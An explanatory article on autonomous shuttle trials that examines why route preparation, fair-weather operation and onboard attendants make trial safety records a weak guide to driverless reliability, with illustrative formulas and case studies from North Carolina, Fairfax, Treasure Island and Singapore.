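# Autonomous shuttle trials and the gap between demonstrated capability and deployed reliability

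## What the shuttle trials were

An autonomous shuttle is a small electric bus that drives itself at low speed along a short fixed route. A typical model carries ten to fifteen people, about half of them standing, and cruises at 10 to 12 miles per hour. Since the mid-2010s, cities, universities, parks and business districts have run hundreds of trials, nearly always with a trained attendant on board who could take over. Sponsors hoped the shuttles would cheaply link railway stations to places that ordinary buses serve badly. Few trials became lasting services, even where the shuttles had carried passengers safely.

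Driverless shuttles predate the trials. The ParkShuttle in the Netherlands has run between a business park and a metro station since 1999, with no attendant on board, by following magnets in the roadway. Newer shuttles need no magnets. *Low-Speed Automated Shuttles* (Cregger, Dawes and colleagues, 2018), a survey for the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, traces their spread to CityMobil2, a European research project that ran from 2012 to 2016 on a budget of €15.5 million. Seven cities hosted its shuttles for a few months each, and the vehicles covered about 26,000 km and carried more than 60,000 passengers. The survey concluded that the project had shown such shuttles to be feasible and safe, but it also listed difficulty navigating even simple routes among the project's problems. Both findings can be true, so a record of safe trips is hard to interpret.

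### The vehicles and how they drive

Three purpose-built models dominated the early trials: the EZ10 from the French company EasyMile, the Arma (later the Autonom) from its French rival Navya, and the Olli from the American firm Local Motors. They are boxy, low-floored cabins with no steering wheel or brake pedal. Other companies added sensors and software to existing vehicles. May Mobility and Optimus Ride converted small Polaris electric cars that seat up to six, and Drive.ai ran converted Nissan vans in Arlington, Texas, at up to 35 mph.

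Vans have since become more common. The Federal Transit Administration's *Transit Bus Automation Quarterly Update Q1 2024* (2024) reports the launch of a one-year service with an automated van at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. The National Academies' *Low-Speed Automated Vehicles (LSAVs) in Public Transportation* covers a plan in Jacksonville, Florida, to replace an elevated people-mover with shuttles. Jacksonville later chose a fleet of converted Ford vans.

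The purpose-built shuttles all drive in a similar way. *CASSI Program Development* (Searcy and Good, 2025) describes EasyMile's EZ10 and Navya's Autonom, which North Carolina's transport department tested between 2020 and 2023. Engineers first map the route and store a three-dimensional model of it. As the shuttle drives, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) builds a new model of the surroundings, and software compares it with the stored one to work out the vehicle's position. Satellite positioning provides a second estimate. The Autonom refined that estimate to within centimetres with an antenna on the site, while the EZ10 used lidar and vertical panels beside the route. Wheel sensors and a unit that measures acceleration and rotation track the vehicle's movement. The software then keeps the shuttle on a path that engineers set in advance.

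The shuttles also used lidar to detect obstacles, and they stopped, often suddenly, when something was in their path or too close to it. Neither model could steer round an obstacle by itself, so the attendant had to drive past it by hand with an industrial controller and switch the automation back on once the way was clear. Shuttles of this generation could hardly tell one object from another. Cregger and colleagues warned that a pedestrian, a flock of birds and a bag in the wind might all produce the same response. On the North Carolina shuttles, the cameras were used only for supervision, not for detecting obstacles. Traffic lights were also difficult for the shuttles, and several trials solved this by fitting the lights with radio transmitters so that the vehicle received a signal when the light was green.

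Much of the driving ability therefore came from outside the vehicle, from the stored map and the equipment and alterations along the route. The system could work well on a known route past known objects, but a parked delivery van could stop it.

### How many trials, and what they were for

By the beginning of August 2018, Cregger and colleagues had identified more than 260 shuttle projects in North America, Europe, Asia, Oceania and Africa. The count includes planned, running and finished projects, and about half were short demonstrations lasting from a few hours to several days. The team thought its list leaned towards the United States and towards projects with coverage in English. Most trials running at the time used one or two vehicles.

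Later US figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets vehicle safety standards and exempts imported vehicles that do not meet them. In an April 2025 letter, NHTSA (2025) reported that 347 automated vehicles were imported under these exemptions from 2016 through 2024, for 295 projects in 31 states, or little more than one vehicle per project. The total includes automated vehicles other than shuttles and leaves out trials that needed no exemption, so it gives only a rough sense of the scale of shuttle trials.

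The sponsors were transport departments, transit agencies, city governments, universities, property developers and sometimes the shuttle makers. They often hired an established bus operator such as Transdev, Keolis or First Transit to staff the vehicles. Arlington leased two EZ10s for $265,213, according to the National Academies, and paid First Transit separately to run them. USDOT's *Automated Vehicles*, a 2019 briefing, puts a four-month test in Minneapolis at $200,000 and a pilot in Denver at $150,000. North Carolina split the lease and operating costs equally with each host community. These sums are small for public transport, but they leave out much of the work. One sponsor told Cregger and colleagues that staff time had exceeded expectations by 300 percent. They found no American trial that charged a fare.

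In the long run, sponsors wanted to close the gap between stations and destinations and to run thinly used routes more cheaply. The savings depended on removing the attendant, since a shuttle with a paid attendant may well cost more than a van with a driver. In the short run, sponsors wanted to gather data, attract technology companies and introduce the public to the technology. Some said they did not want to fall behind other cities. Arlington's two stated goals were to understand the technology better and to expose residents and visitors to it. A trial can meet the second goal without producing any evidence on whether the shuttle could run a bus route. Cregger and colleagues found that many sponsors had not defined their goals well enough to know what to measure.

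### Why a Level 4 vehicle ran at Level 2 or 3

Makers and agencies usually described the shuttles by the levels of automation that SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human remains the driver and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a human must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system does all the driving and handles its own failures, with no human in reserve. It does so only within its operating domain (the standard's term is "operational design domain"), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the maker designed it to drive or a regulator allows it to.

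Cregger and colleagues classed the shuttles as Level 4 because their makers intended them to run without a driver, but the shuttles fell short of that in practice. A Virginia Tech team put an EZ10 on public roads expecting it to operate at Level 2, although EasyMile advertised Level 4 capability within certain operating domains. *Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area* (Hong, Klauer and colleagues, 2022) reports lower speeds than the team had expected, frequent switches out of automated driving and a regular need for the attendant to step in. The team concluded that the vehicle was not yet operating at Level 4 on routes of moderate complexity. Searcy and Good place the North Carolina shuttles at "conditional driving automation", which is Level 3. Yet the attendants there also had to monitor the vehicle's operation, which is closer to the human's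 job at Level 2.

The same vehicle could carry all these labels because the levels describe how human and machine divide the work, not how often the machine succeeds. An engineer can design a shuttle for Level 4 in good faith while every operator runs it with a human ready to take over. A buyer who reads "Level 4" in a brochure learns what role the maker intended for the software, but still has to find out how many trips it will finish without human help.

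### The American exemption

Federal law shaped the trials in the United States. A vehicle with no steering wheel or brake pedal does not meet federal safety standards, so an operator importing one for use on public roads needs NHTSA's permission. The usual route is an exemption for research, demonstrations and a few other purposes, known as "Box 7" after the box on the import form.

NHTSA staff often reviewed a proposed shuttle route turn by turn. The permission letter then named the route and set the conditions. A company that wanted to add one stop often had to apply for an amendment. NHTSA (2025) described this process in a January 2025 proposal for a new programme, which it has since withdrawn without ending the existing exemption. In North Carolina the conditions included a top speed of 12 mph, although the shuttles' makers advertised maximum speeds of 15 to 25 mph. The University of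 Michigan's Navya shuttles also kept to 12 mph, according to Mcity (2018), the university's centre for automated vehicle research.

NHTSA enforced limits on how the shuttles could be used. In March 2018 it let Transdev import an EZ10 for a demonstration project at Babcock Ranch, a new town in Florida. Transdev then used the shuttle to take children to school, which it had not disclosed, and NHTSA ordered it to stop immediately. The rule did not cover trials away from public roads, so Arlington needed no exemption for its first shuttles, which ran on a park path. They still averaged 8 mph on a path full of walkers and cyclists.

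A separate exemption allows commercial use, but its requirements are much stricter. One version requires the applicant to prove that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. By January 2025 NHTSA had received fewer than five such requests for automated vehicles and had granted one. The shuttles therefore had permission to run as experiments, which is weak evidence that any regulator thought them ready for ordinary service.

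### Capability, reliability and the meaning of a safe ride

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under suitable conditions, while deployed reliability is how often it does its job in regular service without failing or needing human help.

If a shuttle completes nineteen of every twenty loops without human help, a visitor who rides one loop will most likely see a perfect run. The shuttle is clearly capable of driving the route, but the same vehicle running twenty loops a day will need help about once a day on average. If failures fall at random, it will get through a day unaided a little more than one day in three (0.95 to the power of 20 is about 0.36), and through a five-day week less than once in a hundred weeks.

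The distinction between demonstrations, trials and regular service also matters. A demonstration is a public event meant to show that a system works. Shuttle demonstrations typically took place in a car park, on a campus or on a closed road, often alongside a conference. A trial, or pilot, is a service that runs for a limited time, usually some months or a year, so that its sponsors can learn from it. Regular service has no planned end, and people arrange their day around it.

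Trials often doubled as demonstrations. Arlington's shuttles worked at more than 100 events in a year, of which 78 were at the city's stadiums and 35 were demonstrations for the public or invited groups. Cregger and colleagues praised the "fit and finish" of many shuttle models but called them prototypes that might need frequent help from the attendant.

Such help is usually called a disengagement, a switch from automated to manual driving that either the vehicle or the attendant may start. Trials did not all count disengagements the same way. North Carolina's operators logged the place and reported cause of each one. In 2025, NHTSA opened its exemption to American-built vehicles and granted the first to the robotaxi company Zoox. In the grant letter, NHTSA (2025) asked for reports of unplanned disengagements, chiefly those at times or places not set before the trip. A shuttle that hands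 over to its attendant at the same awkward junction on every loop could therefore have many disengagements under the first method but few under the second.

A shuttle trial that carried passengers without harm shows at least that the vehicle could cover that route on those days with that attendant aboard. Four features of the trials make it uncertain whether the shuttle could do the work of a bus. Sponsors chose and altered the route to suit the vehicle. The attendant dealt with trouble before it could cause a failed trip or a crash. The figures that operators reported depended on what they chose to count. The shuttles also ran for few miles and hours, which left little opportunity for something to go wrong.

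## How routes were prepared to suit the vehicle

Bus planners usually start from where people want to go, but shuttle sponsors also had to consider which roads the vehicle could manage, and this narrowed their choice of routes. Searcy and Good report that North Carolina had a shortlist of eight places for its first trial, with routes of one to six miles. The state picked the shortest, a one-mile route on a university campus. The university would share the cost, one vehicle was enough, and the route matched one that EasyMile had suggested.

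### Choosing the road

After four trials, the North Carolina programme preferred paved routes with light traffic, no railway crossings, no roadworks and as few merges or lane changes as possible. Planners also had to check slopes, because a climb drains the battery.

Unprotected left turns, in which a vehicle crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow, were a particular problem. The shuttle would stop and wait for the attendant to check that the road was clear and press a button on a touchscreen, so planners tended to route it around such turns. At the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, the detour avoided this manual check but made the route between stops less direct and the ride longer.

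Searcy and Good also collected similar lessons from trials in other states. Utah's transport department took an EZ10 to eight sites and concluded that the shuttle needed a very simple environment to operate safely. Bus planners would normally make the timetable one of the last things to compromise on, but the team in Columbus, Ohio, advised sponsors to be flexible about journey times and the gaps between shuttles, because the route had to minimize the attendant's interventions.

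### Mapping and equipping it

Once sponsors had chosen a route, engineers mapped it. For the EZ10 trials in North Carolina, they drove the shuttle itself along the road with its sensors running. For the Navya trials, they mounted a scanner on an ordinary vehicle. The shuttles used these maps to find their position, so the programme advised choosing roads that would stay the same. After a significant change, such as construction, engineers had to map the route again.

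On open ground, the lidar had too few features to match against the map. Minnesota's transport department, MnDOT, had this problem when it tested an EZ10 shuttle on a track with no buildings or trees beside it. The shuttle needed signposts every 100 feet and small blank panels every 700 to 800 feet (MnDOT, 2018). With these in place, it kept to its line within a centimetre, so precisely that its wheels wore ruts in a short gravel stretch.

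The route also needed mobile coverage throughout, and tall buildings or dense foliage could interrupt the satellite signal. The Charlotte trial lost many service hours to signal loss and to tracing its cause.

At the Wright Brothers National Memorial, on the North Carolina coast, the shuttle slowed wherever the verge had grown tall, so staff had to mow more often. In the town of Cary, where the trial ran from March to June, crews had to trim back the spring growth. MnDOT's tests help to explain why plants beside the route mattered. In those tests, the shuttle stopped for a roadworks barrel about two feet outside its wheel path and could slow for one as much as six feet away.

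In North Carolina, at least six months passed between the first discussion of a route and the first day of service. After that, the operator had to give NHTSA at least seven days' notice of any change, even just to run the same loop in the opposite direction.

### Staying out of bad weather

Earlier American trials had not tested the shuttles in winter, and MnDOT set out to do so. Its consultants ran the EZ10 round a closed 0.83-mile circuit on 11 days in December 2017 and January 2018, at up to 11 mph. They tried it on dry pavement, natural snow, ice and road salt, and hired snowmaking machines to control the conditions. They also put barrels, cars, pedestrians and a bicycle in its way.

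On dry pavement, the shuttle followed its route and kept a safe distance from everything the testers put in front of it, day and night, though blowing dust or weeds occasionally made it brake. An inch of settled snow in calm air made little difference, but the sensors registered falling or blowing snow as an obstacle, so the shuttle repeatedly slowed or stopped. It stopped in the cloud from a snowmaking machine and drove on once the team had switched off the blower and the snow had settled. On one bitterly cold day, it braked for the exhaust fumes of a passing car.

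On ice and packed snow, the wheels slipped, the shuttle lost track of its position, and the automation sometimes disengaged. Cold also drained the battery faster, especially below 0°F with the heater running.

These tests used one vehicle on an empty track. They are good evidence of which conditions stopped the shuttle, but weak evidence of how often a shuttle in service would encounter those conditions.

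In the week before the 2018 Super Bowl in Minneapolis, MnDOT offered the public rides in the same shuttle on one block of a downtown street, which the organisers had closed to other vehicles and pedestrians. Over three days 1,279 people rode, and the shuttle ran without major disruptions. Some riders said they would like to see it outside such controlled conditions.

Snow fell the day before a demonstration at the State Capitol in March, and ploughing left banks along the route that had not been there when engineers mapped it. The shuttle kept slowing down, especially on the turns, until maintenance vehicles removed the banks. Organisers of another demonstration, in Hennepin County, waited a week for the snow banks to melt. About 3,100 people rode the shuttle during the project, according to MnDOT (2024), and opinion was favourable. These riders travelled on routes that staff had cleared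 or closed for the occasion, and did not see the worst failures, which happened on a test track in front of a handful of engineers.

Regular trials mostly dealt with bad weather by suspending service. All four North Carolina trials did so at times, and even light rain could disturb the sensors. Suspending service is the right decision for passengers when rain impairs the sensors, but it also means that a trial's driving record comes mainly from fair days.

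### A harder route in Virginia

By contrast, the Virginia Tech team that judged its EZ10 short of Level 4 chose a route in Fairfax County, outside Washington, that would meet a real transport need by linking a metro station to a business district. The team accepted busier and more complicated roads than the model usually ran on, with two to four lanes, a 25 mph limit, two sets of traffic lights and several stop signs. Hong and colleagues first reported the results, and a later paper on the same trial, *Infrastructure-Based Performance Evaluation for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV)* (2023), traces the shuttle's problems to particular features of the road.

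The researchers fitted five cameras to the shuttle. EasyMile supplied a log of every stop and takeover, and trained staff watched the video around each one to judge its cause. The researchers also divided the route into 54 sections, noted the features of each, and calculated the number of events per mile for each kind of road. They recorded 852 events while the shuttle was in service from October 2020 to May 2021. The software made 148 emergency stops and the attendants made 449 gentler ones. Attendants steered round an obstacle by hand 189 times, and the other 66 events concerned traffic lights.

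Four-way junctions with stop signs had the highest rates of attendant stops, manual detours and what the team called safety-critical events, meaning conflicts in which someone had to act to avoid a crash. There were 41 of these events and no crashes. Three-lane roads with a shared turning lane in the middle were also difficult, because drivers overtook the slow shuttle and cut in ahead of it. The three worst places on the route were two left turns at junctions and a sharp left curve.

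Traffic lights caused fewer problems than the team had predicted, although at least once a week the shuttle was still in a junction when the light turned yellow or red. Emergency stops and safety-critical events were unexpectedly most frequent where the road had a right-turn lane. The team suggested that attendants may have paid less attention during right turns because they are easier. If so, removing only the left turns from a route would not solve the whole problem.

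The Fairfax shuttle averaged 6 to 8 mph, and the team recommended limiting the use of such vehicles in normal traffic. The figures come from one vehicle that ran four hours a day, four days a week, during the pandemic, when traffic was unusual. Attendants also made more gentle stops as they learned which situations would trigger a hard one, so the stop rates partly reflect their habits. Even so, the junctions and left turns that caused the most trouble resemble the features that planners elsewhere tried to avoid. The same vehicle would have had a better record on an easier route.

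### When the road changed on Treasure Island

Maps of Treasure Island, in San Francisco Bay, are hard to keep current because builders are putting up 8,000 homes there and laying out a new street grid. The Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency's *The Loop Final Evaluation Report* (2024) covers the free shuttle service that the agency ran on the island with Beep, an operator of automated shuttles.

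The agency had planned the service around the ferry terminal, where passengers could change for downtown San Francisco. The only road linking the terminal to the island's homes and businesses, Seven Seas Avenue, was new and had narrow lanes, with nowhere for a shuttle limited to 12 mph to pull over and let traffic pass. NHTSA raised this problem when it reviewed the route, and the agency dropped the terminal before launch, although people on the island had asked for a stop there. The agency had also considered running to the neighbouring island, Yerba Buena, to test the shuttles on a range of slopes, but concluded that existing models could not do it. The remaining route was a 1.5-mile loop with seven stops, parallel to an existing bus line.

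Service began in August 2023. In September the county transport authority told riders that the shuttle would skip the community centre for an undetermined period because of construction (SFCTA, 2023). Shuttles also kept losing their signal near that stop, even after Beep added a second mobile provider. Most losses lasted one to three minutes, but some required a full restart. In October a rainstorm damaged the lidar on one vehicle, and replacing and recalibrating the sensor took nearly a month. During a week of roadworks in November, disengagements per mile reached almost twice the rate of any other week in that month's report.

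A new road layout on 9th Street ended the service on 10 December because the shuttle's stored map no longer matched the street. A bus driver would have followed the new lanes. The agency and Beep found that remapping the route would take too long and cost too much, so the trial ended after four months instead of the planned nine. SFCTA's *Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency approves AV shuttle pilot final report* gives ongoing construction as the reason for the early end.

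### How the mix of conditions sets the score

Choosing easy roads and fair weather can raise a trial's reliability figure without any change to the vehicle. To see by how much, sort the trips by the conditions in which they took place and number the conditions i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let rᵢ be the success rate in condition i, the share of trips there that the shuttle finishes without human help. Let qᵢ be the share of the trial's trips that took place in that condition, and pᵢ the share that would take place in it in regular service. Then

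measured reliability = Σ qᵢrᵢ

deployed reliability = Σ pᵢrᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the conditions. The success rates are the same in both lines, and only the weights differ.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Condition | Success rate (rᵢ) | Share of trial trips (qᵢ) | Share of service trips (pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, route as mapped | 99% | 98% | 60% |
| Parked vehicle or roadworks on the route | 70% | 1% | 25% |
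| Rain or snow | 40% | 1% | 15% |

The shuttle succeeds on 98% of trips in the trial (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.40) and 83% in service (0.60 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.40), with identical software and no misreporting. Passengers would see a failure about once in 53 trips during the trial and about once in six in regular service.

Another town can put its own weights into the formula only if the sponsor publishes the trial's success rate for each condition, rather than a single overall figure such as 98%. A dry, quiet town with shares of 85%, 12% and 3% would expect a success rate of about 94% from the same invented shuttle.

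Reweighting works only if the trial included enough difficult trips. In a trial of 500 trips with the shares above, only five would meet an obstruction. The shuttle would complete all five about one time in six (0.7 to the power of 5 is about 0.17), and the sponsor might then conclude that obstructions caused no trouble. If the operator suspends service whenever it rains, the trial yields no success rate for rain. In the example, deployed reliability could then be anywhere from 77% (if every wet trip failed) to 92% (if every one succeeded).

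The method also assumes that each condition means the same thing in the trial and in service. If "rain" includes both drizzle and storms, but it only drizzled during the trial, the results will be misleading. The Fairfax study comes closest to providing the figures this method needs. It reports events per mile by type of road, but it counts interventions rather than completed trips.

### The case for a restricted route

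A shuttle operator can fairly answer that every transport system restricts where it runs. People don't call trams unreliable for being confined to rails, and the Dutch ParkShuttle, with its magnets in the road, is similarly restricted. Level 4 applies only inside an operating domain, so choosing that domain carefully is part of the engineering. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Future automated shuttle deployments should incorporate route design features* (2025), which draws on the North Carolina trials, recommends simplified, dedicated or controlled routes for this reason.

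The argument is sound, because if the operator of a regular service keeps the route as clear as it was in the trial, the shares pᵢ in the formula will match the shares qᵢ and the trial's figure will hold. That depends on whether anyone will keep up each piece of preparation. Mowing a verge every fortnight is cheap, and an antenna can stay where it is. Closing a city block to all other traffic, or clearing the snow banks after every snowfall, is much harder to sustain. Even a dedicated lane needs policing. Shuttles in Orlando, Florida, ran in a bus lane, and service stopped when parked vehicles or construction blocked it for long periods.

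A result obtained under restricted conditions misleads when someone reports it without mentioning those conditions or applies it outside them. MnDOT avoided the first mistake in Minneapolis by stating that the smooth rides took place on a closed block. It came closer to the second when it concluded from a test track and some short demonstration routes that the technology had "good applications for use throughout the state". Its own tests had shown the shuttle stopping for falling snow.

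Restricting a route can also make the service less useful, which a reliability figure does not measure. The Treasure Island agency's seven-stop loop would not have taken anyone to the ferry even if it had run perfectly.

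## What the onboard attendant did

Route preparation removed many difficulties before service began, and the attendant dealt with those that remained. On many routes the shuttle could not finish a loop unless the attendant intervened. Job titles such as "safety operator" suggest someone who waits for a rare emergency. CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) reports that attendants in Singapore, where new shuttle trials opened to the public in 2026, have rejected the idea that they "sit there and do nothing".

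### Driving work

According to Searcy and Good, the North Carolina shuttles waited at every stop sign and unprotected left turn for the attendant to check the road and press the button. Each time, the attendant judged whether the gap in traffic was large enough, which is one of the harder parts of driving. A loop with four stop signs needed at least four such decisions, even when nothing went wrong. The automation stayed on while the attendant pressed the button, so none of these decisions would count as a disengagement.

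*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account from the attendants' side. The shuttle it describes ran for 13 weeks early in the Covid-19 pandemic, between two residential communities and a medical centre. It had a team of four attendants, carried about 1,500 passengers and drove itself most of the time. However, the software could not interpret the movements of crossing traffic, so after some stops the attendant decided when to set off again. At four-way junctions, the lidar sometimes detected too few features to match against the map, and the attendant drove across manually.

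Attendants also drove round parked cars and roadworks by hand, as in other trials. On cold days, the lidar registered steam from manholes as a solid object, and the shuttle sometimes sped up and braked repeatedly until the attendant drove it through.

Before switching the automation back on, the attendant had to bring the shuttle within three metres of its programmed path and within ten degrees of the right direction. If the positioning system had failed and the attendant had not noticed, the shuttle could brake hard or turn sharply. It once swerved by nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the attendant off the seat.

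When the software malfunctioned in North Carolina, staff sometimes had to reset the whole system. Attendants also stopped the shuttle when they saw trouble coming. Singapore requires operators to specify when an attendant should take over or use the emergency brake, according to its Ministry of Transport's *Strengthening Safety and Handover Protocols for Deployment of Self-Driving Shuttle Buses*. Officials and university researchers review these plans before the vehicles go onto public roads.

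What an attendant had to do is better evidence that a shuttle needed one than the attendant's presence, which the law may require anyway. *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) describes German studies with an EasyMile shuttle whose software did all the driving, though the law still required a safety operator on board. New Jersey's transit agency tested a Navya shuttle and found that it could not run consistently without an attendant's supervision, even on a closed track at a former airport.

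### Looking after passengers

A driverless service must also replace the work that attendants did for passengers. At the Wright Brothers National Memorial, the shuttle's wheelchair ramp came out 193 times in 54 days of service, compared with seven times during the whole trial in Cary and none at Charlotte. Some shuttle models have no automatic ramp or no automatic way to secure a wheelchair, so a person has to do that work. In the trial that Zhong and colleagues describe, older and disabled riders considered the attendant essential, though some other passengers were surprised to find one on board.

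Attendants explained the technology and answered questions, with mixed results. Those in Orlando, who did not work for the transit agency, could not direct riders to popular destinations or tell them about changes to holiday hours. At the Wright Brothers memorial, attendants gave visitors inconsistent information, and the North Carolina programme later recommended a script. Remote staff could do this part of the job through a screen or loudspeaker, but they could not secure a wheelchair.

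### Working round the shuttle's weak points

Attendants learned where the shuttle was likely to fail and adjusted their routine. In Orlando they regularly stopped 30 feet short of the marked stops, because driving up to them could trigger a disengagement that required a hard reset.

This was probably the best choice for most passengers, who would rather walk a few steps than wait while the system restarted. It may have been worse for a wheelchair user, since the ramps need a suitable kerb and the stop might have had the only one. It also removed evidence that the shuttle could not reliably reach its own stops, because a log of disengagements would show nothing unusual on a trip where the attendant had avoided the problem.

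Zhong and colleagues describe the same kind of learning. Over the 13 weeks, their attendants learned to recognise patterns in the failures and took over before the shuttle reached a known trouble spot. The Fairfax attendants also learned to stop the shuttle gently before the software stopped it hard. A trial can therefore run more smoothly from month to month because the attendants know the route better, even if the software has not improved. An operator who moves the service to a new town with a new team loses that part of the progress.

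### How a good attendant hides errors

The effect on safety figures is easy to write down. Suppose the automation makes λ dangerous errors per 1,000 miles, meaning errors that would end in a collision if nobody stepped in, and the attendant catches a share h of them. Then

collisions the public sees per 1,000 miles = λ(1 − h)

If a hypothetical shuttle has λ = 2 and its attendant catches 95% of its errors (h = 0.95), the public sees 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 collisions per 1,000 miles, or one in 10,000 miles. Without the attendant, the same shuttle on the same route would have two collisions per 1,000 miles, twenty times as many.

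A short trial would probably not reveal the problem. The Wright Brothers shuttle made 809 trips on a 1.5-mile route, or about 1,200 miles if each trip was a full loop. If errors occur at random, the hypothetical shuttle would have about an 89% chance of covering 1,200 miles without a collision if the attendant were aboard, and about a 9% chance otherwise.

Removing the attendant multiplies the collision rate by 1/(1 − h), so a better attendant makes the trial's record a poorer guide to driverless operation. The four shuttles in this table are also invented, and all would have the same public record.

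| Dangerous errors per 1,000 miles (λ) | Share the attendant catches (h) | Collisions per 1,000 miles with attendant | Collisions per 1,000 miles without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.1 | 2 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 10 |

The first and last shuttles cannot be distinguished by collision rate alone, although without an attendant one is a hundred times more dangerous than the other.

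Singapore's first quarterly report on its automated vehicles, published on 4 December 2026, covers seven incidents since July, none of which caused an injury, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). The headline of Wong (2026), *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*, mentions only the accident-free rides. Where an attendant was on board, the record reflects the combined performance of the vehicle and the attendant.

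The formula leaves out collisions that attendants cause. In January 2026, a self-driving shuttle on test in Punggol, Singapore, detected an object that was not on the road and moved into the next lane as a precaution. The attendant saw no reason for the move and took over, but could not complete the manoeuvre in time, and the shuttle hit a road divider. Singapore's Land Transport Authority ran a simulation and concluded that the shuttle would probably have finished the move safely if the attendant had not intervened (LTA, 2026). If attendants cause c such collisions per 1,000 miles, the total collision rate is λ(1 − h) + c. Driverless operation would remove c, so the change in risk depends on λ, h and c.

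### Which takeovers prevented a crash

Counting every takeover as a prevented collision would make λ far too high. Attendants took over to pass parked vans, to spare passengers a jolt, or because they were unsure. Even a frightening case can be hard to classify. In November 2026 a test vehicle belonging to the ride-hailing company Grab was turning left in Punggol when a girl stepped into the road. According to the regulator's preliminary account, reported in *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026), the vehicle had been tracking her and began to brake and steer away before the attendant took over and did both further. The girl stopped, and a woman pulled her back. Nobody can tell from the video whether the software alone would have avoided her.

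One way to find out whether a takeover prevented a collision is to simulate the event without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes such simulations for Waymo's robotaxis around Phoenix, Arizona. The team gave the software that had been running at the time the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data, and simulated what it would have done in the next few seconds. They then checked whether the simulated path crossed the recorded path of anyone else. If it did, the other driver might still have reacted differently to the simulated car, so the team replaced the recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and checked again for contact.

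Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the simulation showed no contact. It did show contact in 27, which implies that there were more than 27,000 disengagements in all. Over the same miles the cars were in 19 real contacts, some of them very minor. (A twentieth occurred in a separate 65,000 miles without an operator.)

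These counts give a rough value for h. The operators prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%, and without them the rate would have risen from about 3.1 to 7.5 contacts per million miles. The 59% figure understates their skill because most of the real contacts were other drivers hitting the Waymo car from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent. Of the 31 contacts that were not rear-end collisions, operators prevented at least 25, or about 81%. Many of these 31 also began with another driver's mistake, so they are a more direct measure of what the operator added to the car's safety than of software errors.

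The answers also depend on assumptions about how other people drive. In one of Waymo's simulated collisions, a car was travelling the wrong way at night. The team assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to swerve, so the simulation ended in a head-on crash. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), which presents a platform for testing automated cars in a mixture of real and virtual traffic, describes an operator who took over during a left turn and let an oncoming car go first. In a simulation from that moment, the software completed the turn with gentler braking because the simulated oncoming driver slowed down. If that driver had been less willing to slow down, the takeover might have looked justified. Schwall and colleagues accept that such simulations are informative but not definitive.

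Outside researchers can't run these replays without the vehicle's data and software. The manufacturer in Zhong and colleagues' trial refused to release its operating data, so the researchers had to rely on what the attendants had seen.

This kind of replay also misses most of the help that a shuttle needed, because it tests only for collisions, and a shuttle that waits behind a delivery van until the van leaves doesn't hit anything. Without an attendant to make the 189 manual detours in Fairfax County, the shuttle would rarely have crashed, but it would nearly always have left passengers waiting, which is a serious failure for a bus service.

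To pass Singapore's readiness assessment for running without an attendant, a vehicle must cover a sufficient distance on the actual route with no need for intervention, according to the Ministry of Transport's *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (2026). This avoids having to decide which takeovers were necessary. The requirement is sensible, but an attendant who is slow to step in will produce longer runs than a cautious one in the same vehicle.

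### Watching a machine that is usually right

The share of errors the attendant catches, h, can change. People who monitor something for long periods tend to miss more as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and they have little reason to stay alert when the machine rarely fails. Better software can therefore weaken the safeguard. Suppose an upgrade cuts the invented shuttle's errors from 2 to 0.5 per 1,000 miles, but the attendant now catches only 80% of them, down from 95%. The collision rate would stay at 0.1 per 1,000 miles, even though the software made a quarter as many errors.

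A trial cannot easily measure h, because nobody knows how many errors the attendant missed without consequence. In Zhong and colleagues' trial, the shuttle braked for a fallen traffic cone, then apparently stopped detecting it, drove on and crushed it with an attendant on board. If the cone had been a metre to the side, the error might have gone unnoticed. Experimenters avoid this problem by introducing failures deliberately. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020) uses this method.

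Participants sat at a steering wheel and drove through simulated traffic in which obstacles appeared suddenly. The experimenters told them that the automation would always switch on and steer them clear. Over nine drives they met eight obstacles, and the weather and surroundings changed each time. In the tenth drive the automation failed without warning. It either did nothing about an obstacle or steered towards oncoming traffic when the road ahead was clear.

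The experimenters therefore knew exactly when the automation had failed and could count who coped, which no shuttle trial's records allow. But the design tests only how people respond to a surprise after a short run of successes. A shuttle attendant may watch hundreds of uneventful loops before having to intervene, and ten short drives cannot show how much attention fades over that time.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants supervised a robot as it explored an area and decided when to step in. Novices waited for obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, and one said afterwards that they could have intervened earlier. Experienced participants gave the robot more time and acted when they saw it working inefficiently or failing. An attendant can easily see that a shuttle has stopped for steam, but there is no obvious sign when it drives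 on towards something it has not detected. Inexperienced attendants are therefore likely to be worst at catching the most dangerous errors.

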